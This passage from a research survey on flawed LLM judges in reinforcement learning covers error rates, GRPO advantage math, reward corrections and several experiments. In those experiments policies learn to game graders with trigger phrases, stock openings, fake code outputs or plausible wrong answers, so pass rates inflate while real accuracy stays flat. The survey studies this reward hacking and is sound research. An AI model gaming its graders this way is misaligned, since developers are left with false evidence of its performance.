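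The wording of an answer can also sway a judge. Zhou cites Singhal and colleagues (2023) for evidence that judges prefer longer answers, and Sharma and colleagues (2023) for the finding that both people and preference models may choose a convincingly written answer over a correct one. Gupta and Joshi report a more recent experiment by Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in which a policy was trained against a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward vanished, so much of what it had learned was a way of writing. Some judges also accept answers that have no content.

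Length matters less in some settings than older work suggests. In Zhou's GSM8K experiment, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

The judge's instructions also matter, and with a weak judge they can almost entirely determine how lenient it is. Under a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted none of the wrong programs in Zhou's coding test, but only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. Its J was 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.05 with the second, so neither prompt produced a useful judge. In the guessing model, the change of prompt moved P_+ from 0 to 0.97 and left the judge's ability about the same.

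Zhou then used strict and lenient prompts to select the best of 16 programs for each of 120 problems. With Llama as judge, the judge-truth gap for the selected programs rose from −0.11 under the strict prompt to +0.72 under the lenient one. Gemma-3-12B was already lenient under the strict prompt, and its gap rose only from 0.52 to 0.64.

Better instructions can sometimes do more than shift the threshold. In the Countdown experiment described earlier, only the most explicit of four prompts kept the judge reliable throughout training. But when Thakur and colleagues tested four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens, detailed guidelines slightly improved the best judges' agreement with people and reduced the weaker judges' agreement. They guess that a weak judge cannot follow many instructions at once.

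### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

A judge's TNR depends on whose answers it is judging. Gupta and Joshi cite a result from *Variation in Verification* (2025), in which the TNR of a reference-free judge fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger. The judge went from accepting about a third of wrong answers to about five-sixths. If its TPR had been 0.95 throughout, for example, J would have fallen from 0.63 to 0.12.

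The same paper used GPT-4o to filter answers from models of different strengths. The filter helped weak-to-medium models most, and brought some of them much closer to the accuracy of stronger ones. It helped the strongest models less, because they had fewer mistakes to remove and a judge with a falling TNR misses a larger share of them.

One explanation for the fall is that stronger models' wrong answers are more plausible. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes, such as a calculation that breaks off halfway. A strong model makes fewer of these, so a larger share of its wrong answers looks sound but has a subtle flaw. Problem difficulty probably contributes too, because strong models fail mainly on hard problems, which are also more likely to be too hard for the judge. In the same set of results, the judge rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and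 only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Leniency alone would not lead it to reject so many correct answers to hard problems.

This is a problem for self-improvement, which is supposed to make the policy stronger. A judge could become more lenient during training even if the policy never learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi call this a hypothesis for now, because the evidence comes from comparing different models rather than from following one model through training.

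The share of wrong answers among those the judge accepts can fall even when its TNR falls. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while the judge's TNR falls from 0.68 to 0.17 and its TPR stays at 0.95. The share of accepted answers that are wrong drops from 34% to 18% because the policy makes fewer mistakes. But the judge has become much worse at catching the remaining mistakes, which further training needs to correct.

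### Graders that reject too much

Some graders instead reject too many correct answers. In tests by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J was still 0.59, far higher than the typical judge's in the Python experiment. However, the wrong answers in these tests were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes on its own.

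Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with an answer key, also tend to be strict. On the 500 MATH-500 answers from Cai and colleagues, such a checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones. In one case the key gave a probability as 448/15625 and the checker rejected 0.028672, the same number in decimal form. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where there are more ways to phrase an answer.

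Rule-based graders can also be too lenient. One checker in the survey accepted any answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Unit tests run a program only on selected inputs, so they accept faulty programs that handle those inputs correctly. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader is too lenient or too strict depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a set of rules or a model.

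Thakur and colleagues found a more puzzling exception. The judges closest to human opinion tended to produce more false negatives than false positives, although most of the judges they tested leaned towards "correct" when guessing. Both findings can hold because the first compares counts of mistakes, not rates. In the guessing model, false negatives outnumber false positives whenever the share of correct answers is greater than P_+. That share must exceed 69% for GPT-4 Turbo (P_+ = 0.69) and 90% for Llama-3 70B, so the explanation may not cover every judge.

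The same model can be a strict or lenient judge depending on the task, the prompt and which model wrote the answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13% of its own wrong answers and 48% of Qwen3-4B's. On code, it accepted either none of the wrong answers or 92% of them, depending on the prompt. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's false-positive rate with the prompt, task and policy that the training run will use, rather than look it up.

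## How much random error in the judge training can bear

Random errors in a judge mostly slow training down, provided the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues derived this prediction in January 2026, and most experiments with artificial errors agree with it. It applies only if the errors don't depend on any feature of the answer that the policy could learn.

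### How far the pass rate can stray from accuracy

If a is the policy's true accuracy, the earlier formula for the pass rate can also be written as

pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a from both sides, and writing TPR as 1 − FNR, gives

judge-truth gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

Accepted wrong answers widen the gap and rejected correct answers narrow it. Because these effects can cancel, a small gap doesn't show that a judge is good. At an accuracy of 0.4, a judge with an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.6 has a gap of zero, so the measured accuracy is right, but its J is also zero.

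The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − a. Zhou checked how close training on a judge's verdicts comes to this ceiling. Qwen3-4B, held to about 21% accuracy on GSM8K, had a ceiling of 0.79 and reached a gap of 0.74. On a variant of the same problems where the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 84%, its ceiling was 0.16, and the gap reached only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was 89% accurate and the gap was slightly negative. A lenient judge therefore has little room to overstate the accuracy of a policy that is usually right. Zhou calculates the ceiling from accuracy before training, which works only while accuracy holds steady. If training makes the policy worse, the ceiling rises.

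### Why the sign of J decides the direction

GRPO's advantage formula uses the mean reward of a group and its standard deviation, σ. When an acceptance earns 1 and a rejection 0, the mean in a large group is the pass rate and σ is √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate)). A correct answer earns a reward of TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so their average advantages are (TPR − pass rate)/σ and (FPR − pass rate)/σ. The pass rate drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

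advantage gap = (TPR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

In the earlier example with 100 answers, that is 0.45/0.47, or about 0.96. Rad and colleagues then work out how fast accuracy changes on a single question. In the simplest version of their model, where answers are just right or wrong and η is the learning rate,

rate of change of accuracy = η × (J / σ) × [a × (1 − a)]²

The formula contains one factor of a × (1 − a) because GRPO compares answers within a group and can learn only when correct and wrong answers both occur. It contains the other because an update of a given size changes a probability least when that probability is close to 0 or 1. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong answers become more common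 until they replace the correct ones. J is positive exactly when the accepted answers contain a larger share of correct ones than the full set does.

While J stays positive, random errors affect the speed of learning but not its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but this rule of thumb leaves out the effect of the errors on σ. For a judge with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, the estimate is exact when the policy is right half the time. When the policy is right 10% of the time, the same judge slows learning by a factor of about three.

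The most important assumption is that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Otherwise J can fall as the policy shifts towards the wrong answers that the judge accepts. The model also treats each question separately, so the relevant J is the judge's J on that question. A judge with an average J of 0.4 could still have a negative J on the hardest questions and train the policy towards wrong answers there.

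The policy must also get a question right some of the time. At an accuracy of exactly zero, the formula gives no change, however good the judge is. Finally, the model assumes large groups, small updates and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Developers often include such a penalty, and the predicted accuracy then settles somewhere between the reference model's level and 100%. In that case, judge errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

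### Two judges with the same J

Models can learn at very different speeds from two judges with the same J. For example, a lenient judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.55 and a strict judge with a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05 both have a J of 0.40.

| True accuracy | Judge | Pass rate | Judge-truth gap | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lenient | 59% | +0.49 | 16% | 0.81 |
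| 10% | Strict | 9% | −0.01 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 50% | Lenient | 75% | +0.25 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 50% | Strict | 25% | −0.25 | 90% | 0.92 |
| 90% | Lenient | 91% | +0.01 | 94% | 1.40 |
| 90% | Strict | 41% | −0.49 | 99% | 0.81 |

When 10% of the policy's answers are correct, 84% of the answers that the lenient judge accepts are wrong. The policy should still improve, because 90% of all its answers are wrong, a larger share than among the accepted ones. But it should improve more slowly than with the strict judge. GRPO gives accepted answers a larger advantage when fewer are accepted, and the strict judge accepts few, so the advantage is +3.2 with the strict judge and only +0.8 with the lenient one.

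The order reverses when the policy is 90% accurate. The lenient judge's rejections are now rare and stand out, while the strict judge rejects more than half of the correct answers. In theory, a policy that starts out mostly wrong would learn fastest from a strict judge at first and from a lenient one later.

Small groups reduce the difference between the two judges' advantage gaps. If the policy writes eight answers to each question at 10% accuracy, the strict judge rejects all eight about 47% of the time, and those groups give no training signal. The lenient judge gives all eight answers the same verdict in fewer than 2% of groups. Averaged over all groups of eight, the advantage gaps are about 0.94 for the strict judge and 0.75 for the lenient one, much closer than the 1.40 and 0.81 in the table.

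### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers flipped verdicts at random to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

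| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The results change direction where the formula predicts. A J of −0.1 wiped out nearly all of the model's ability, although J may not have stayed at that value during training. The paper suggests that the failing policy may have written longer answers, some of which ran past the length limit. The training software gave those answers a reward of zero even if they were heading towards a correct solution, which would have lowered J further.

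The experiment doesn't settle whether random errors only slow training or also limit the accuracy a model can reach. Accuracy kept rising in the runs with a positive J, but they all ended after two passes through the data, so it is unclear whether the noisier runs would have caught up. For a developer with a fixed budget, the loss was large. At a J of 0.3, the errors removed 60% of the model's improvement when they were all false negatives and 78% when they were all false positives.

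False positives probably did more damage because the policy was usually wrong. At its starting accuracy, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, or about 0.75 and 0.60 in groups of eight. Rad and colleagues connect the result to their long-run rates of convergence, but those rates predict a better result for the judge without false negatives, which did worse. The rates also describe a policy close to perfect accuracy, and this one never got past 21%. For a policy that is already right most of the time, the formula predicts that false negatives do more damage, but the experiment did not include such a policy.

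### Why other experiments disagree

Other groups have found both more and less tolerance of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. It did not learn when the team reversed the rewards for half the questions, as expected at a J of zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

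Training on code also appears to tolerate more error in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) than in the work of Rad and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, where the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they either inverted the test results for the whole group of answers, with a set probability, or left them all unchanged. At error rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0 out of 100 reached without errors. At 30% it was two points lower.

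The evidence for that tolerance is limited because all the scores come from the same 90 problems. At an error rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The best scores fell by about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, the model's best score was 60, up from 49 before training. Plesner and colleagues deducted points for answers without a code block and never inverted that penalty, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

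At a J of 0.7, the model trained by Rad and colleagues lost more than a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained by Plesner and colleagues lost less than a point out of about 40. One reason may be that Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average update is multiplied by J but keeps its direction. Independent errors also scramble the ranking within a group. With 10% of groups inverted, Plesner and colleagues recorded an average best score of 89.1, compared with 90.0 without errors. When they inverted 10% of answers individually, the score was 86.4, though from only two runs.

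The advantage-gap formula supports the same conclusion when rewards are 0 or 1. When 90% of answers are correct, independent errors in 10% of rewards cut the gap from 3.33 to 2.08, whereas inverting every reward in 10% of groups cuts it only to 2.67. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore affect training differently, depending on whether their errors fall on whole questions or on single answers.

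Another reason for caution is that Qwen models can improve on some tests even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen model, so this may not explain their result, but it makes a high MATH-500 score weaker evidence that training worked despite the errors.

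Llama's collapse may not be entirely due to the errors either. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on code without grading errors, its score peaked at 65.8 and fell to 50.5. With 10% of groups inverted, it peaked at 65.1 and ended at 54.2. The task and training method were different, but these runs suggest that the model's score can fall during such training even when the grading is error-free.

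The effect of random errors also depends on the training set-up. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed time with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and the theory predicts lower final accuracy under those conditions. They also left out clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

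Some of the disagreement disappears when random errors are separated from other kinds. Gupta and Joshi contrast these experiments with one by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had written. These errors were not random, because they matched mistakes the model was already making. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

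### Are false positives always worse?

People who can make a judge stricter or more lenient have to choose between aiming for high precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and high recall (the TPR). The code experiment by Rad and colleagues supports aiming for precision, but only for a policy that is usually wrong. Plesner and colleagues seem to offer a broader test, because they trained Qwen3 8B with 25 combinations of FNR and FPR, with both rates between 0.05 and 0.50. The table gives the best score out of 100 for some of these combinations.

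| FNR | FPR | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 89.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 89.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 87.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 86.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 88.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 85.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 78.1 |

High rates of both errors clearly hurt. False positives look worse than false negatives in the comparison between 0.50 and 0.05, but false negatives look worse in the comparison between 0.50 and 0.15. Almost every combination was run only once, so chance alone could produce differences of this size.

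More runs of this design would not have shown which error is worse either. For each group, the software made one random draw to decide whether to turn every pass into a fail, and another to decide whether to turn every fail into a pass. If neither change happened, the rewards were correct, and if both happened, they were reversed. If only one happened, every answer got the same reward, so the group gave no signal about correctness. Swapping the FNR and FPR doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes, so the two errors differ only in small effects of the formatting penalty.

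Plesner and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from their results that either precision or recall matters more in general. Gupta and Joshi had cited the paper as advice to prioritise precision. The best choice probably depends on how often the policy is right, as in the example of the two judges, and on whether the policy can learn to trigger the false positives.

Real judges can do far more harm than these artificial errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with verdicts from Qwen3-4B, the policy's best score was 70.4, lower than with 40% of groups inverted at random. Yet this judge accepted more than 90% of the correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training. A judge with 81% accuracy would have a J of 0.62 if its errors were random and equally common in both directions,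 and the policy should then have improved.

### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can adjust its rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first, backward correction, replaces each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

On average, this gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, just as a perfect judge would. In the example with 100 answers, the FPR is 0.50 and J is 0.45, so an acceptance becomes +1.11 and a rejection −1.11. The rewards for the 40 correct answers (38 accepted, 2 rejected) then average 1, and those for the 60 wrong answers (30 accepted, 30 rejected) average 0.

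The correction makes rewards more variable. For a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.85, J is only 0.10, so an acceptance earns a reward of +1.5 and a rejection −8.5. A few unlucky verdicts can then dominate an update. When J is zero, the correction is impossible because the verdicts contain no information to recover.

The second method, forward correction, needs only the FNR. It gives each accepted answer a weight equal to the FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1. In the example, these are +0.05 and −0.95. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −0.45, which is −J, for wrong ones. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, and correct answers gain what the wrong ones lose. Because the method never divides by J, it avoids the extreme values.

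Neither correction works if a developer feeds the corrected rewards into GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards and leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues apply their corrections in place of GRPO's normalised advantage.

In mathematics experiments with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, small models trained with either method did nearly as well as those trained without errors. Forward correction was less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates, while backward correction performed worse when the estimates were too high. The team also tested forward correction on a real rule-based checker, estimating its FNR by sending some rejected answers to a small language-model judge. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the checker alone.

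In the same experiment, training with a language-model judge's verdicts as the reward worked less well than training with the checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2% to 29.6% with a judge and to 41.1% with the checker. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7% with a judge. Cai and colleagues did not test whether a correction could improve the results of training with such a judge.

They did test errors that depended on the format of an answer. The FNR was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, and the FPR was 0.2 for all of them. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for every format. A positive J may therefore not be enough once errors depend on the answer. The model reached 31.2% with backward correction and 31.9% with forward correction. But only the false negatives varied with format, so the judge was not especially likely to accept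 any particular kind of wrong answer from the policy.

Neither correction can handle wrong answers of that kind, because both use only the verdict and the overall error rates. Suppose the 30 accepted wrong answers in the 100-answer example all share a feature that the judge always accepts. Backward correction gives each of them a reward of 1.11, while correct answers get 1 on average. Forward correction gives each a weight of +0.05, while correct answers average zero. With either method, the policy learns to prefer wrong answers with the feature to correct ones.

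Measuring the error rates again during training would not solve this, because both corrections require a positive J, and in this example J turns negative once every wrong answer has the feature. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tried either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They also report that in Zhu and Kang's experiment, with labels taken from the model's own mistakes, forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

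## How a model learns to produce wrong answers the judge accepts

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without information about how the judge works. It first happens to sample a wrong answer that the judge accepts partly because of some feature, such as a stock phrase or a tidy layout. Training then makes answers with that feature more likely, often on other questions too. In the next round, more of the policy's wrong answers have the feature, so the judge accepts a larger share of them. Its false positive rate rises even though the judge itself has not changed.

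Suppose a judge is perfect except that it accepts every answer containing a certain phrase. The policy's answers are right 20% of the time, whether or not they contain the phrase, and this accuracy doesn't change as the phrase becomes more common.

| Answers with the phrase | FPR | J | Pass rate | Judge-truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 24% | +0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% | +0.40 |
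| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 96% | +0.76 |

At the start this judge looks excellent. But under GRPO a wrong answer with the phrase has an advantage of +1.78, the same as a correct answer, while a wrong answer without the phrase has −0.56. Accuracy could rise as well, but the phrase is probably easier to learn because it works on every question, while the right answer to one question seldom helps with the next. Once 95% of answers have the phrase, the judge accepts every answer in about 70% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no learning signal.

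### Planting a flaw in an exact checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this process under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can mark exactly, and added one flaw at a time to the marking program. They then trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, sampling four answers to each question. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

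| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

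When the judge accepted half of all wrong answers at random, the Qwen model scored about three points lower. When the judge accepted any answer containing one particular word, the model scored 0.6%, losing nearly all the ability it had before training. The results were similar with two related training methods, with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and in repeat runs with three random seeds.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they led the models to write different kinds of answers. When the trigger was the polite word, a model opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. The checker accepted every such answer, right or wrong, so training rewarded both equally and the model stopped improving. It kept much of its underlying ability. In 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model still found the right answer at least once for 90.0% of questions, compared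 with 91.0% after training with the exact checker. When the trigger was the name of the programming language, the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. They had no way to run the program, so the result was nearly always wrong.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did far less damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first almost no answer earned a reward. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo learned to add repeated English words, which stopped the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both models still had to solve the math problem to earn a reward.

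### When a trigger stops progress and when it destroys ability

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that sampled answers containing the trigger would have had with a perfect checker. It is positive when those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same questions, and negative when they are right less often.

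They then looked for three-token phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage, and for each of about a quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative conditional advantage. In each run, the checker accepted any answer containing the chosen phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

| Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase before training | Final accuracy |
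|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

When a phrase had a positive value, it spread and stopped progress. The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but one did no harm and the other destroyed the model's ability. The harmless phrase was rarer and faded out as the model learned to solve the sums. The other was common enough for the rewards to reinforce it before that could happen, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Before training, all four checkers had a J of roughly 0.85 to 0.95, and neither J nor the FPR would have ranked the four outcomes correctly.

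Training can even go worse with a checker that has a lower FPR. One flawed checker accepted any number within a set distance above or below the right answer. When the team halved that range by having the checker accept errors on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

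Whether a policy exploits a trigger also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted the name of the programming language only half of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and accuracy rose almost as fast as with the exact checker. The odds of a reward offer a simpler explanation for this than the one Gupta and Joshi give, which is that the conditional advantage was too low. That measure depends only on which answers are truly correct, so it does not change with how often the checker accepts the trigger. If answers with the trigger are nearly always wrong, they earn a reward about half of the time, and they stop being worthwhile once the policy solves more than half of the sums honestly. If the checker accepts the trigger 80% of the time, the policy has to solve more than 80% of the sums before honest answers do better. In the 80% run, the Qwen model's accuracy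 first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps.

A policy also has to write the trigger before training can reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming language's name that served as one trigger, so that flaw had no effect on it. A feature the policy can't control well is hard to exploit. When the checker accepted answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the flaw only slowed training.

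When the exact checker marked one step in ten, most of the runs that had stalled made slow progress instead. Preventing the collapse required using the exact checker on every second step. Even then, most models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

These flaws were artificial and simple, and the marking program was not a language model, but policies have found comparable flaws in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the policy's outputs turned into a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted. They also report that Li, Wu and Liu trained ten copies of a policy against a judge on maths problems, and five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. Someone reading a few outputs would notice either failure immediately. A policy that learns to write complete, plausible but wrong solutions is harder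 to catch.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

Zhou studied that harder case in July 2026, using GSM8K and the reasoning-suppressed answer format described earlier. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them between 0 and 1 without an answer key. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as acceptances. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. Zhou measured accuracy on the 1,319 test problems by comparing the model's final answers with the dataset's answers, which were never used in prompts or rewards.

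| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Judge-truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| FPR | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| J | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The first three rows after training are averages over three runs, and the last two rows come from the run with the smallest change. The TPR was 0.96 both before and after training, so the judge accepted correct answers as readily as before. J fell because the judge now accepted nearly all the wrong answers too. In a longer, five-round experiment, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

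The final gap of 0.735 overstates what training did, since more than two-thirds of it was there at the start. Training added about 0.23.

A self-judge changes whenever the policy does, so the rise in the FPR could have come from a more lenient judge rather than from different answers. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.89. In the same test, the FPR rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.60 to 0.89 with Qwen3-14B. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had replaced wrong answers that the judge rejected with ones that it accepted.

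A control run suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate. Zhou repeated the training with the same data and method, but used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the preferred answers. The judge-truth gap then changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge's verdicts as the reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 in this comparison and accuracy did not change. The experiment is good evidence that judge-based training can inflate the pass rate. But accuracy rose little even with perfect rewards, so the experiment can't show how much real progress a lenient judge would prevent in a longer or better-designed run.

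### Do other judges accept the same mistakes?

If the policy had only learned the quirks of one judge, a developer could detect this with a different judge. Zhou gave answers the policy wrote before and after training to four models that had not been used in the training.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the self-judge | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
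| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |

All four judges accepted more wrong answers after the policy's training, so the policy had learned something that works on judges in general. Zhou calls this a blind spot shared by judges without an answer key. The FPR rose by 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen models, which belong to the policy's own family, by 15 points for Gemma and by only 9 for Llama. Llama's J fell mostly because its TPR dropped from 0.75 to 0.65, meaning that it also rejected more correct answers.

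The fall in J matters more to a developer than its cause. The best of these judges, Qwen3-14B, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Training with an outside judge did not solve the problem either. When Llama's verdicts were the reward for the Qwen policy, the judge-truth gap still ended at about 0.40.

### Chance, accuracy and the limits of the experiment

The same training does not always lead to hacking. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test questions. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 and the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly and the FPR did not rise. All five runs began with the same model, so the difference came from chance, presumably from which answers the policy sampled and training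 reinforced early on. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The policies also differed in answer length. Qwen's accepted wrong answers got shorter, while Gemma's outputs in the three affected runs grew so long that 40% to 44% of them hit the length limit, up from 14%. A developer who watched only for growing length would have noticed the problem with Gemma but missed it with Qwen.

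When Llama-3.1-8B served as both policy and judge, the gap between pass rate and accuracy grew much less. Zhou suggests that a strict self-judge, as Llama was before training, leaves the policy little to exploit, although a low starting FPR did not prevent exploitation in the experiments with planted triggers.

How far these results apply elsewhere is uncertain. The study is a preprint by one author, and most of the training used school maths and small updates to the model. Above all, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the gap was much smaller, at about 0.09, but that figure comes from a single run. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, though few answers were wrong.

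Zhou sees suppressed reasoning as a stand-in for any situation in which a policy is often wrong, such as work at the edge of its ability. Some evidence from code supports this. In the LiveCodeBench test described earlier, Qwen3-1.7B could reason freely but got only about 30% of its programs right, and when it judged its own programs, the pass rate it gave was already 0.275 too high. But Zhou did not train a model on those verdicts. A policy that fails because a problem is hard may make different mistakes from one that fails because it isn't allowed to reason, and those mistakes may be easier or harder for a judge to catch.

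### An accidental case with an answer key

Hacking can also appear in an ordinary training run, even when the judge is given the correct answer. The blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one case, from a project on teaching models when to decline a question. The project had 16 training runs, combining four models with four mixtures of rewards. One run used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer.

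For about 400 steps nothing unusual happened. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the model had never trained on. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump.

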